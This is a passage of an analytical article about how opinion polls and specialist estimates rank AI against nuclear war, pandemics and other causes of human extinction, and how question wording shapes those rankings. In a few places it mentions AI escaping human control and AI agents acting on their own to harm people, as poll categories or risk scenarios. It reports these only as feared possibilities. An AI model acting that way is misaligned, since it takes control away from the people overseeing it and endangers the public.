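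Their participants also said how many times safer each item needed to be, or how many times riskier it could become, for its risk to be acceptable. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet the average answer was that no change was needed. We can't tell from the average whether most people accepted the risk or whether people who wanted handguns to be far safer cancelled out people who would have tolerated more danger. Motor vehicles had a lower risk score, but people who had judged risk wanted them nearly eight times safer. A ranking by perceived risk can differ greatly from a ranking by how much people want something done.

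Averages across hazards are also poor evidence about individuals. People may dread nuclear power more than skiing and rate it as riskier, but it doesn't follow that the person who dreads AI most will give it the highest risk rating. Billet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied differences between individuals in a survey of 1,409 Americans with varied religious beliefs. According to UC Irvine, people's beliefs about when the world will end and who controls that were related to their attitudes to nuclear conflict, pandemics and new technologies. But PsyPost reports that each participant judged only one of five broad categories of risk, so the survey couldn't show how any one person would rank the categories.

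The researchers' choice of items and questions also limits the results. The 1978 list of 30 hazards includes nuclear power but not nuclear war, pandemics or AI. The nine qualities explained about 82% of the variation in the Basel risk scores, and the figure rose to 91% when Hussain and his co-authors added data on which words people associate with each risk. The traditional questions therefore miss some of what makes a thing seem risky, probably including its emotional associations and how often people come across it.

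The scales are also too short for catastrophes. On the 2013 scale, which runs from killing one person at a time to killing large numbers at once, commercial aviation and nuclear power both averaged 6.0 out of 7. That leaves one point to separate a plane crash from the death of everyone on Earth, so the ratings are bound to be insensitive to the number of deaths, even if the raters are sensitive to it.

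### Mistake or value judgement

Researchers disagree about what it means when lay people rank hazards differently from experts, and the disagreement begins with the word "risk". *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two uses of the word. One combines an event's probability with the severity of its consequences. The other refers to how threatening people perceive the event and its consequences to be, which researchers can measure with rating scales.

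Suppose a dangerous sport kills 100 willing participants a year. A chemical plant kills nobody in most years, but each year it has a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people in a town that never agreed to the plant. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If someone ranks the plant as the greater risk, a person who equates risk with expected deaths will say that dread of the accident has distorted the ranking, while a person who thinks that consent, fairness and the loss of a whole town matter in themselves will see nothing wrong with it.

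The ranking alone doesn't show whether the respondent has made a factual mistake or a value judgment, but asking separately about deaths can help. If the respondent believes that the plant kills 1,000 people a year on average, the ranking rests at least partly on a factual mistake, whatever one thinks about consent. If the respondent estimates 100 deaths a year for both hazards and still ranks the plant first, the disagreement is about values.

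By this test, the alarm about nuclear power in the 1970s was partly a dispute about facts, because many people expected a disaster far deadlier than any considered credible in the Reactor Safety Study. They also saw the danger as involuntary and uncontrollable, and people may reasonably give that some weight. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes the lay model of risk as richer than that of technical experts, although a richer model can still contain wrong numbers.

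Friedman's survey separated beliefs about deaths from priorities more thoroughly. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths across the 100 risks was 0.82, so respondents knew fairly well which risks killed more people. Their judgements about how unfair a risk was to its victims and how far the government was responsible for preventing it explained more about their priorities than these beliefs did. Terrorism ranked third as a priority but only 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes. It ranked second for both unfairness and government responsibility. Friedman concludes that priorities like this come mainly from people's values, but concedes that people might cite fairness to justify policies they already support for other reasons.

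There is also evidence that dread affects judgement in ways people might not defend. *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, an article in the American magazine *Pacific Standard*, described a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only figures for its calculated risk and didn't know which technology it was. Knowing the technology's name changed their answers although the risk was the same. But the name may also have brought to mind radioactive waste or nuclear weapons, which the figures may not have covered.

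However, dread doesn't necessarily make people think a hazard is more likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* notes that people dread nuclear war intensely but think it relatively unlikely. The voters who judged existential AI scenarios to be serious but improbable made the same distinction.

Experts' own values can affect their view of AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared academic AI experts with the general public. In judging AI's overall value, the public gave its risks about half as much weight as its benefits, while the experts gave the risks about a third as much weight as the benefits. If experts are calmer about AI than the public, it may be because they are better informed or because they care more about what AI could achieve.

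Mandel argues that experts and the public agree about the danger of AI, unlike that of nuclear power. The main evidence is that 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, close to the 3% given by AI experts. But this compares the groups on only one risk. Mandel gives no figure from the graduates for nuclear war, so we can't tell whether they ranked AI above nuclear war. Graduates may also think differently from the rest of the public. In YouGov's 2025 poll of American adults, far more people picked nuclear war than AI.

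The defence of lay ratings is weaker when the question is about human extinction. Every cause of extinction kills everyone, so the number of deaths can't justify ranking one above another, though consent and responsibility could still differ. People might find it worse for humanity to die because of a machine that a few companies chose to build than because of an asteroid, and might want governments to work harder to prevent extinction by AI even if the two were equally likely. That would be a value judgement about priorities. But if a pollster asks how likely each cause is, and someone gives AI a higher figure because extinction by AI would be more unjust, the answer is a mistake on either view of risk.

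## How AI's rank in opinion polls changes with the question

In April 2023, two organisations asked Americans what might cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely of five causes. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last with 4%, behind climate change, asteroid impacts and pandemics. YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about each of nine causes. AI came fifth, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it.

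The same people could rank AI low on one poll question and high on another. Suppose everyone thinks nuclear war has a 2% chance of ending humanity and AI has a 1% chance, and is worried about both. If a pollster asks for the single most likely cause, 100% will choose nuclear war and nobody will choose AI. If the pollster asks whether they are concerned about each risk, 100% will say yes to both. Neither result shows that everyone thinks nuclear war is twice as likely as AI to end humanity, because the percentages are the share of people who gave each answer, not how large they think each risk is.

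### Choosing causes from a list

In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 1,128 American adults chose up to three causes from a list of eleven. Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth (16%), just above volcanoes and tsunamis (15%), a religious apocalypse (12%) and the bees dying out (11%). The other options were solar flares, zombies and aliens.

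Six weeks later, YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) put the same question to 1,101 people who had just answered ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world. Claims that the Rapture would happen on 23 September had prompted those questions. Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids kept their order. AI fell four points to 12% and dropped to seventh place, behind volcanoes and a religious apocalypse. The earlier questions may have influenced people's answers, but the fall is also close to what chance could produce between two samples of this size. The top four places look reliable, at least for this question, but small differences decide whether AI comes fifth or seventh.

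AI is also far behind nuclear war in other Western countries. YouGov asked the question in the United States and eight of these countries in August 2025. In each country, 9% to 16% of people picked AI and 53% to 65% picked nuclear war.

Because people could pick only three causes, AI's share depends on what they think of the others. In the August poll, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to pick AI, at 18% to 12%. They may fear AI more, or they may have had a pick left over because fewer of them chose climate change. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern when people could pick only one cause, with 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats choosing AI.

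The political pattern looks different when people rate their concern about AI directly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the question format, because liberals are not the same group as Democrats and their concern has risen since 2023. Still, anyone relying on the list question could easily be wrong about which side of American politics worries more about AI.

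### Naming causes without a list

A list can also suggest causes that people would not have thought of themselves. To avoid this, *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) used an open question. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the researchers asked 1,452 British adults what would be most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, and gave them three blank spaces for their answers. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results. They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

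Elsey and Moss compare their survey, in which people answered unprompted, with a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list. About 17% of people picked AI from the list, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% picking it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Part of the difference between the surveys comes from how many answers people gave. Nearly everyone in the unprompted survey filled all three blanks, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two items each. The extra answers should have raised every cause's share in the unprompted survey, which makes AI's lower share there more striking.

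Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that would ease once a pollster's list had presented AI as a normal answer. The unprompted figure measures how many people have the idea in mind if the first explanation is right, but understates that number if the second is.

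The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of these risks, has asked Americans a similar question four times. It asks for three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, in order of probability. The group counts a person as aware of the risk from AI if any of the three answers mentions AI, robots or computers, but doesn't count "technology". The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The published figure ignores the order of the answers, so someone who wrote AI first counts the same as someone who wrote it third.

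These surveys are small, with about 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The step from 12% to 15% is well within sampling error, but the rise from 7% to 24% is much too large for sampling error to explain. The group calls the method rough. It trusts the trend more than the 24% figure because some people didn't take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves.

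### Rating each cause separately

A rating question avoids the limit on picks because a person can rate every cause highly. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, people rated how likely each cause was to end humanity and how concerned they were about it. AI ranked fifth by concern (46%), behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). By likelihood, AI ranked seventh, ahead of only infertility and aliens.

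AI ranked two places lower for likelihood than for concern, although its own figure barely changed, with 46% concerned about it and 44% calling it at least somewhat likely. An act of God and asteroids both overtook it. Only 42% were concerned about an act of God, but 62% thought one was likely to end humanity. Some believers may expect God to end the world and be at peace with that, and people can expect an asteroid eventually without worrying about one this century.

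YouGov's likelihood question had no time limit, which favours slow or distant dangers. Rethink Priorities set deadlines and estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years, compared with YouGov's 44%. The polls used different answer scales, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. But asteroids could rank well below AI for the next 50 years even if they ranked above it with no time limit.

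"Concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that a person might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, that the thought makes them anxious, or some mixture. When the group asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. People can therefore tell a pollster they are concerned about AI while worrying very little about it day to day.

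The table shows how the gap between nuclear war and AI varies with the type of question.

| Question | Nuclear war or weapons | AI | Nuclear figure divided by AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely of five causes (US, April 2023) | 42% | 4% | 10.5 |
| Name three causes unprompted (Britain, summer 2024) | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |
| Pick up to three from a list of eleven (US, August 2025) | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
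| Rate the likelihood of each of nine causes (US, April 2023) | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Rate concern about each of nine causes (US, April 2023) | 66% | 46% | 1.4 |

Nuclear war ranks above AI in every poll, which is good evidence that the public in these years put it ahead of AI. The ratios in the last column are almost no guide to how many times more dangerous people think nuclear war is, because they are largest when people have the fewest picks and smallest when people can rate every cause. The two April 2023 polls show this most clearly, since they were too close together for opinion to have changed.

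### How a list can create a ranking

The choice of categories can affect answers even when people give probabilities. In 2005, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a tendency they called partition dependence. People who spread probability over a set of categories seem to start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. Dividing a category into several entries therefore increases its total probability.

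Suppose a woman believes that if humanity dies out, the cause has a 60% chance of being nuclear war, 20% climate change, 10% a pandemic and 10% AI. A survey asks her to divide 100% among the causes, and her answers fall halfway between an equal split and her real beliefs. One version lists the four causes. Another replaces AI with three entries: AI weapons, AI that escapes human control, and accidents in systems run by AI.

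| Cause | Her belief | Her answer with AI as one entry of four | Her answer with AI as three entries of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 60% | 42.5% | 38.3% |
| Climate change | 20% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| AI, in total | 10% | 17.5% | 30% |

With four entries, each cause starts at 25%, and her answer for AI is 17.5%, halfway between 25% and the 10% she believes. With six entries, three of them for AI, each starts at about 16.7%. The AI entries together start at 50% and end at 30%, which moves AI from joint last to second. Even with four entries, her answers make nuclear war 2.4 times as likely as AI, although she believes it is six times as likely.

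The polls described so far asked people to choose, name or rate causes, not to divide 100% among them. Partition dependence in the strict sense therefore doesn't apply, but the categories still affect the results. When people choose from a list, splitting a cause can have the opposite effect and lower its rank. If a pollster replaced "nuclear war" with "nuclear war between America and Russia" and "nuclear war between India and Pakistan", people who would have chosen the original item might divide between the two, and each could fall below climate change.

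In the British survey, the ranking depended on how Elsey and Moss grouped the answers. Climate change came first with 58% and weapons of mass destruction second with 42%, but other wars were in a separate category, and pollution and general environmental damage were in another. When they merged the war categories, 75% of people had named some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction, compared with 65% for all environmental causes. This moved war into first place, although people's answers were the same and neither grouping is wrong.

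Polls can also make a cause seem more likely by describing it in more detail. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge how likely an event is by the evidence its description brings to mind. In what is called the unpacking effect, naming particular ways that "extinction caused by AI" could happen reminds people of possibilities the general description didn't bring to mind, so the total probability they assign tends to rise.

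Dividing a risk into separate questions can change its rank. For example, one group might put extinction from nuclear war at 6% and extinction from AI at 5%. Another group with the same knowledge might give 3% to extinction from AI weapons, 3% to extinction from AI that escapes control and 2% to extinction from any other failure of AI. If these categories don't overlap, the total for AI is 8%, which ranks it above nuclear war. A survey with detailed questions about nuclear war and only a two-word mention of AI would push the ranking the other way.

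YouGov's April 2023 poll shows something similar for concern. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Nuclear extinction is one kind of extinction, so anyone concerned about it should also be concerned about extinction in general. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 23% expressed concern about nuclear extinction but not about extinction in general.

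YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. The label may be slightly too strong. Concern is not a probability, and because the general question always came first, some people may have become more worried as they worked through the poll. That would still be a problem for anyone using the figures, because the questions would have produced some of the concern they were supposed to measure.

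Naming AI in the question doesn't always have a large effect. In a survey of 2,177 Americans in February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, a separate YouGov poll found 45% concerned about AI. The second figure should not be higher, since AI is a technology, but the difference is small enough to be sampling error. People asked about a dangerous technology in 2026 may well have thought of AI anyway.

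### Polls that ask only about AI

In the autumn of 2026, several pollsters published alarming figures about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a much broader fear than extinction.

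The Quinnipiac figure is far higher than the one in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adult citizens taken between 31 March and 2 April. There, 45% were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Several things could explain the gap of 28 points:

- Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten human survival. A person can easily believe that without believing that AI will end the human race.
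- YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% took it. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure to about 54%, which closes roughly a third of the gap.
- Six months passed between the polls, and Quinnipiac's followed widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside their developers' control.

The two polls don't show how much each of these contributed. To separate their effects, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different wording of the question on the same day.

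A question about AI alone can't support a ranking, however well it is worded, because it doesn't measure concern about any other risk. If the second figure comes from another poll, the order depends on which AI poll is used. Compared with YouGov's 66% for nuclear weapons in 2023, Quinnipiac's 73% for AI would make AI the public's greatest fear, while YouGov's own 45% for AI in 2026 would put it far below nuclear weapons. Concern about nuclear weapons may also have changed since 2023, and people who are alarmed about AI may be alarmed about other risks too. In the 2023 poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including aliens.

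This problem can arise within a single survey. The Elders' *Existential threats* summarises a poll of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. It reports that 76% considered climate change a significant threat, 71% pandemics and 60% AI. For nuclear weapons, it instead reports that 58% saw them as a source of insecurity. The summary states that people ranked pandemics below nuclear risks, but ordering the four threats by these percentages would put nuclear weapons last. Only the first three figures appear to measure the same thing, and they concern threats in general, with no mention of extinction.

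Polls about AI alone can still show which of its dangers worry people more. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many people in the 73% may therefore have been thinking of human misuse, which overlaps with war and terrorism, rather than machines escaping control.

These beliefs may also be unsettled. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, most thought AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Both could be true, for instance if a fairly stupid AI system controlled nuclear weapons, but many people were probably agreeing with whichever possibility they were asked about. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier Rethink Priorities survey in which Americans estimated the probability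 of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so most people did not have the same level of risk in mind.

### Likely but not a priority

People can think a risk is likely without ranking it among their top political issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

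Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and listed AI as a top issue. Another 25% thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, and about 4% listed AI but did not think extinction was likely. Roughly two-thirds of those who listed AI were therefore worried about something else, perhaps jobs. A ranking of issues by political priority would be a poor guide to which risks people think could end humanity.

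The headline's "don't care" is a harsh reading. Voters could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay rent may put living costs and health care first while still wanting governments to deal with AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Many people who call extinction "likely" may also not mean it the way a forecaster would, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone within a few decades would probably name it as one of their two most important issues. The poll can't show which explanation is right.

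### When opinion really changes

Pollsters have to keep asking the same question to measure a change in opinion. Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys are snapshots. YouGov, which asks people for up to three causes of human extinction, has one of the better series on that subject, particularly in Britain.

YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults the same question in January 2022, and 43% chose nuclear war and 42% climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov asked again. Nuclear war had risen to 61%, while climate change was at 41% and the other causes had hardly moved. Because the question was identical and only weeks or months had passed, this was almost certainly a real change in opinion. It also shows how quickly a gap can open between two causes.

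A disaster doesn't always have this effect. YouGov (2022) reported that 27% of Britons picked a pandemic in 2016 and 30% did in January 2022, a difference within the margin of error, even though COVID-19 had arrived in between. The share who picked climate change rose by 11 points over the same period. Perhaps people concluded from COVID-19 that humanity survives pandemics. If news coverage alone determined these answers, the share who picked a pandemic should have risen much more.

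Repeated polls show different trends for AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's count of people who named AI without prompting more than tripled. But in Britain, the share who picked AI from YouGov's list went from about 17% in 2023 to no more than 16% in August 2025. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending humanity was 46% in two polls in April 2023 and 45% in April 2026.

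The different results are compatible if the unprompted question mainly measures awareness. People who had never connected AI with extinction could not name it in 2022, but they could have picked it from a list or said they were concerned when a pollster raised it. As more of them heard that AI might cause extinction, more would name it unprompted, even if the other poll results stayed the same. This is only a plausible reading, because the polls' countries and dates don't match exactly.

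Keeping a question's wording stable is most useful if small changes to the rest of the questionnaire have little effect, which seems to be the case here. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 asked 20,810 adults about AI surpassing human intelligence and about a letter warning of "profound risks" before asking about extinction. Critics suspected that these earlier questions had frightened people. In the second poll, YouGov removed them from the start, added eight other causes and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share concerned about AI was 46% in both polls. The order of questions therefore seems to have little effect on the level of concern about AI, although a question's format can greatly change AI's rank.

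An unchanged total can also hide movement in opposite directions or in only one group. YouGov found that concern about AI has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, so the political divide on this question is new.

One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's results objected that people may know about the danger from AI but think three other causes are more likely. The reader also pointed out that two people could give the same list, including AI, even if one thought humanity had a 50% chance of dying out this century and the other thought the chance was one in a million.

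The group's representative accepted both points but doubted that they mattered much in practice, because few people take three other causes of extinction seriously. That reply seems inconsistent with the British survey. Climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics were all common answers, and nearly everyone filled all three spaces, so a person who ranked AI fourth had no space left to list it.

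The representative's defence of the trend is better. The group had also asked for probabilities, and many people gave one for AI, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see it as a danger at all. The results of both methods usually moved in the same direction over time. If every survey misses a similar share of people who would put AI fourth, the count will be too low each time but can still show a rise. The trend becomes misleading when concern about another cause changes. If people stopped worrying about pandemics, for example, AI could take their place on many lists without anyone thinking AI had become more dangerous. It is safest to look at all the causes together, as YouGov could do in 2022, when nuclear war rose and nothing else fell.

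## Two tables of extinction risk by specialists, from 2008 and 2020

Specialists in catastrophic risk put AI at the top of their lists before ChatGPT appeared. Two of these lists give a probability for each cause. One comes from a survey at an Oxford conference in 2008, and the other from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

### The 2008 conference survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. For most kinds, they gave separate figures for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths and human extinction. The table shows the median answers.

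| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
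| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, but ranked seventh of eight as a cause of a million deaths. The median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. By contrast, they gave natural pandemics a 60% chance of killing a million people but only a 0.05% chance of causing extinction.

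The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many answered. They advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They also left out blank answers, although a blank may have meant zero. If three people answer 5%, 5% and 1% and two others leave the question blank, the median is 5% without the blanks and 1% if both count as zero. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, add that conference respondents may have influenced one another.

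The list had two rows for nanotechnology and none for climate change, asteroids or supervolcanoes, so the survey can't show where respondents would have ranked those three. Several respondents suggested climate disasters and a totalitarian world government when asked to add other risks.

### The disappearance of nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would build objects atom by atom. By 2015 it had fallen far behind AI in at least one list, a report by Pamlin and Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation. According to Michael Aird's 2020 database of published estimates, they gave nanotechnology a 0.01% chance of killing everyone or permanently ending civilisation within a century, and gave AI between 0% and 10%. Ord's table has no separate row for nanotechnology. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), mentions it in one sentence,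 among technologies that nobody has yet developed.

The drop may have been justified, since years without the technology are some evidence that it won't arrive by 2100. But superintelligent AI didn't exist in 2020 either, and Ord's figure for AI was double the 2008 median. AI's rapid progress between 2008 and 2020 could justify treating the two technologies differently, or specialists may have turned their attention to AI.

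Beard and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a study by Bamber and Aspinall, who asked experts the same questions about sea-level rise two years apart. An expert whose answer changed may have learned something or may never have had a settled view. It is even harder to tell which happened with nanotechnology, because the later figures come from different people. The specialists of 2008 relied on little more than judgement for both of their top two risks, and one of these soon dropped out of the top two.

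The two totals are similar: the 2008 respondents put the chance of extinction from all causes at 19%, and Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6, or about 17%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note the similarity, and Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk* that estimates of 10% to 20% for this century were fairly typical. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Aird also warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates.

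### Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance that each of eleven sources would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The table shows his figures, as Aird lists them, beside the 2008 medians for the closest causes. The comparison is rough because the 2008 figures cover only extinction, and only up to 2100.

| Source of risk | Ord, 2020 | Survey median, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
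| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 (nanotechnology weapons only) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
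| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – |
| *All natural risks except pandemics* | *1 in 10,000* | – |
| *All human-made risks* | *1 in 6* | – |
| *Total* | *1 in 6* | *about 1 in 5* |

The top four rows make up about 98% of the sum of all eleven, and AI alone makes up more than half. "Other human-made risks" covers nanotechnology, dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord thought that dangers nobody has foreseen were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the 2008 median, even though he was estimating a broader outcome over a longer period.

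*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by Aird, quotes Ord's warning to readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective. Ord meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

Errors of that size would leave AI ahead of nuclear war. If the AI figure were divided by three and the nuclear figure multiplied by three, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times the risk from nuclear war. The same adjustment would reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, putting AI at about 3% and pandemics at 10%. Aird doubts that anyone can know these risks even to the nearest factor of ten. If both figures could be wrong by more than a factor of ten, even the order of AI and nuclear war would be uncertain.

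Aird also says that just learning Ord's figures moved his own views significantly towards them. Other readers of *The Precipice* may have been influenced in the same way, so later estimates that resemble Ord's may not be independent support for them.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, citing the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for arms reduction work.

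He saw no clear trend in the risks from pandemics and AI. He found language models somewhat reassuring because they learn about human values from text and are not inherently agents, but he worried about the race between large companies. Companies have since deployed language models as agents on a large scale, which weakens that reassurance.

Ord gave no new numbers. He had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. He could therefore have come to see nuclear war as a greater risk than climate change while keeping both at 1 in 1,000.

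### Natural risks and humanity's record of survival

Ord said in an interview for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that natural risks couldn't really be as high as 1% per century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. With a 1% risk in each, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 540 million.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall use the same reasoning to set limits on the risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is *e*^(−μt), where *e* is about 2.718. They look for the values of μ that would have made humanity's survival very unlikely.

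| Yearly risk | Risk per century | Period survived | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 140 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 870 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 8,700 | 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 10 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true risk is below the first figure and think it is probably below the third. These figures are upper limits, so the risk could be much lower. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks is just under the lowest limit.

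These limits may be too low because of survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can study its own history, so humanity may just have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk of extinction were high, most species that survived to develop science would have done so quickly, and would therefore have a shorter history than ours. In their simplest model, survivorship bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible. Some African communities, for example, were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

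Humanity's survival so far limits how high the total natural extinction risk is likely to be, but dividing that total among volcanoes, asteroids and stars requires other evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of how often a very large volcanic eruption occurs: once every 17,000 years and once every 1.1 million years. Researchers must also judge how likely such an eruption is to kill everyone. People in South Africa thrived through one 74,000 years ago.

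These uncertainties can change the order of natural risks. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* cites Ord's book as saying that supervolcanoes are 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets combined. Pamlin and Armstrong had estimated the risk from asteroids at about four times that from supervolcanoes.

The survival record is also weak evidence about dangers that modern life has made worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that early humans didn't depend on today's fragile global systems. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that travel could help a natural disease spread further. But they calculate that modern conditions would have to have increased the natural risk at least 14-fold for such a disease to pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000.

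### The reasoning behind the AI figure

Our ancestors faced no advanced AI, so we can't use their survival to set an upper limit on the risk from it. Statistics on recent harm don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend line would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

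Ord explained his AI figure in an 80,000 Hours interview that Aird's database quotes. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. He noted that surveys of AI experts and the public also put the first chance at about 50%. For the 20%, he pointed out that researchers trying to align AI with human values were finding the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

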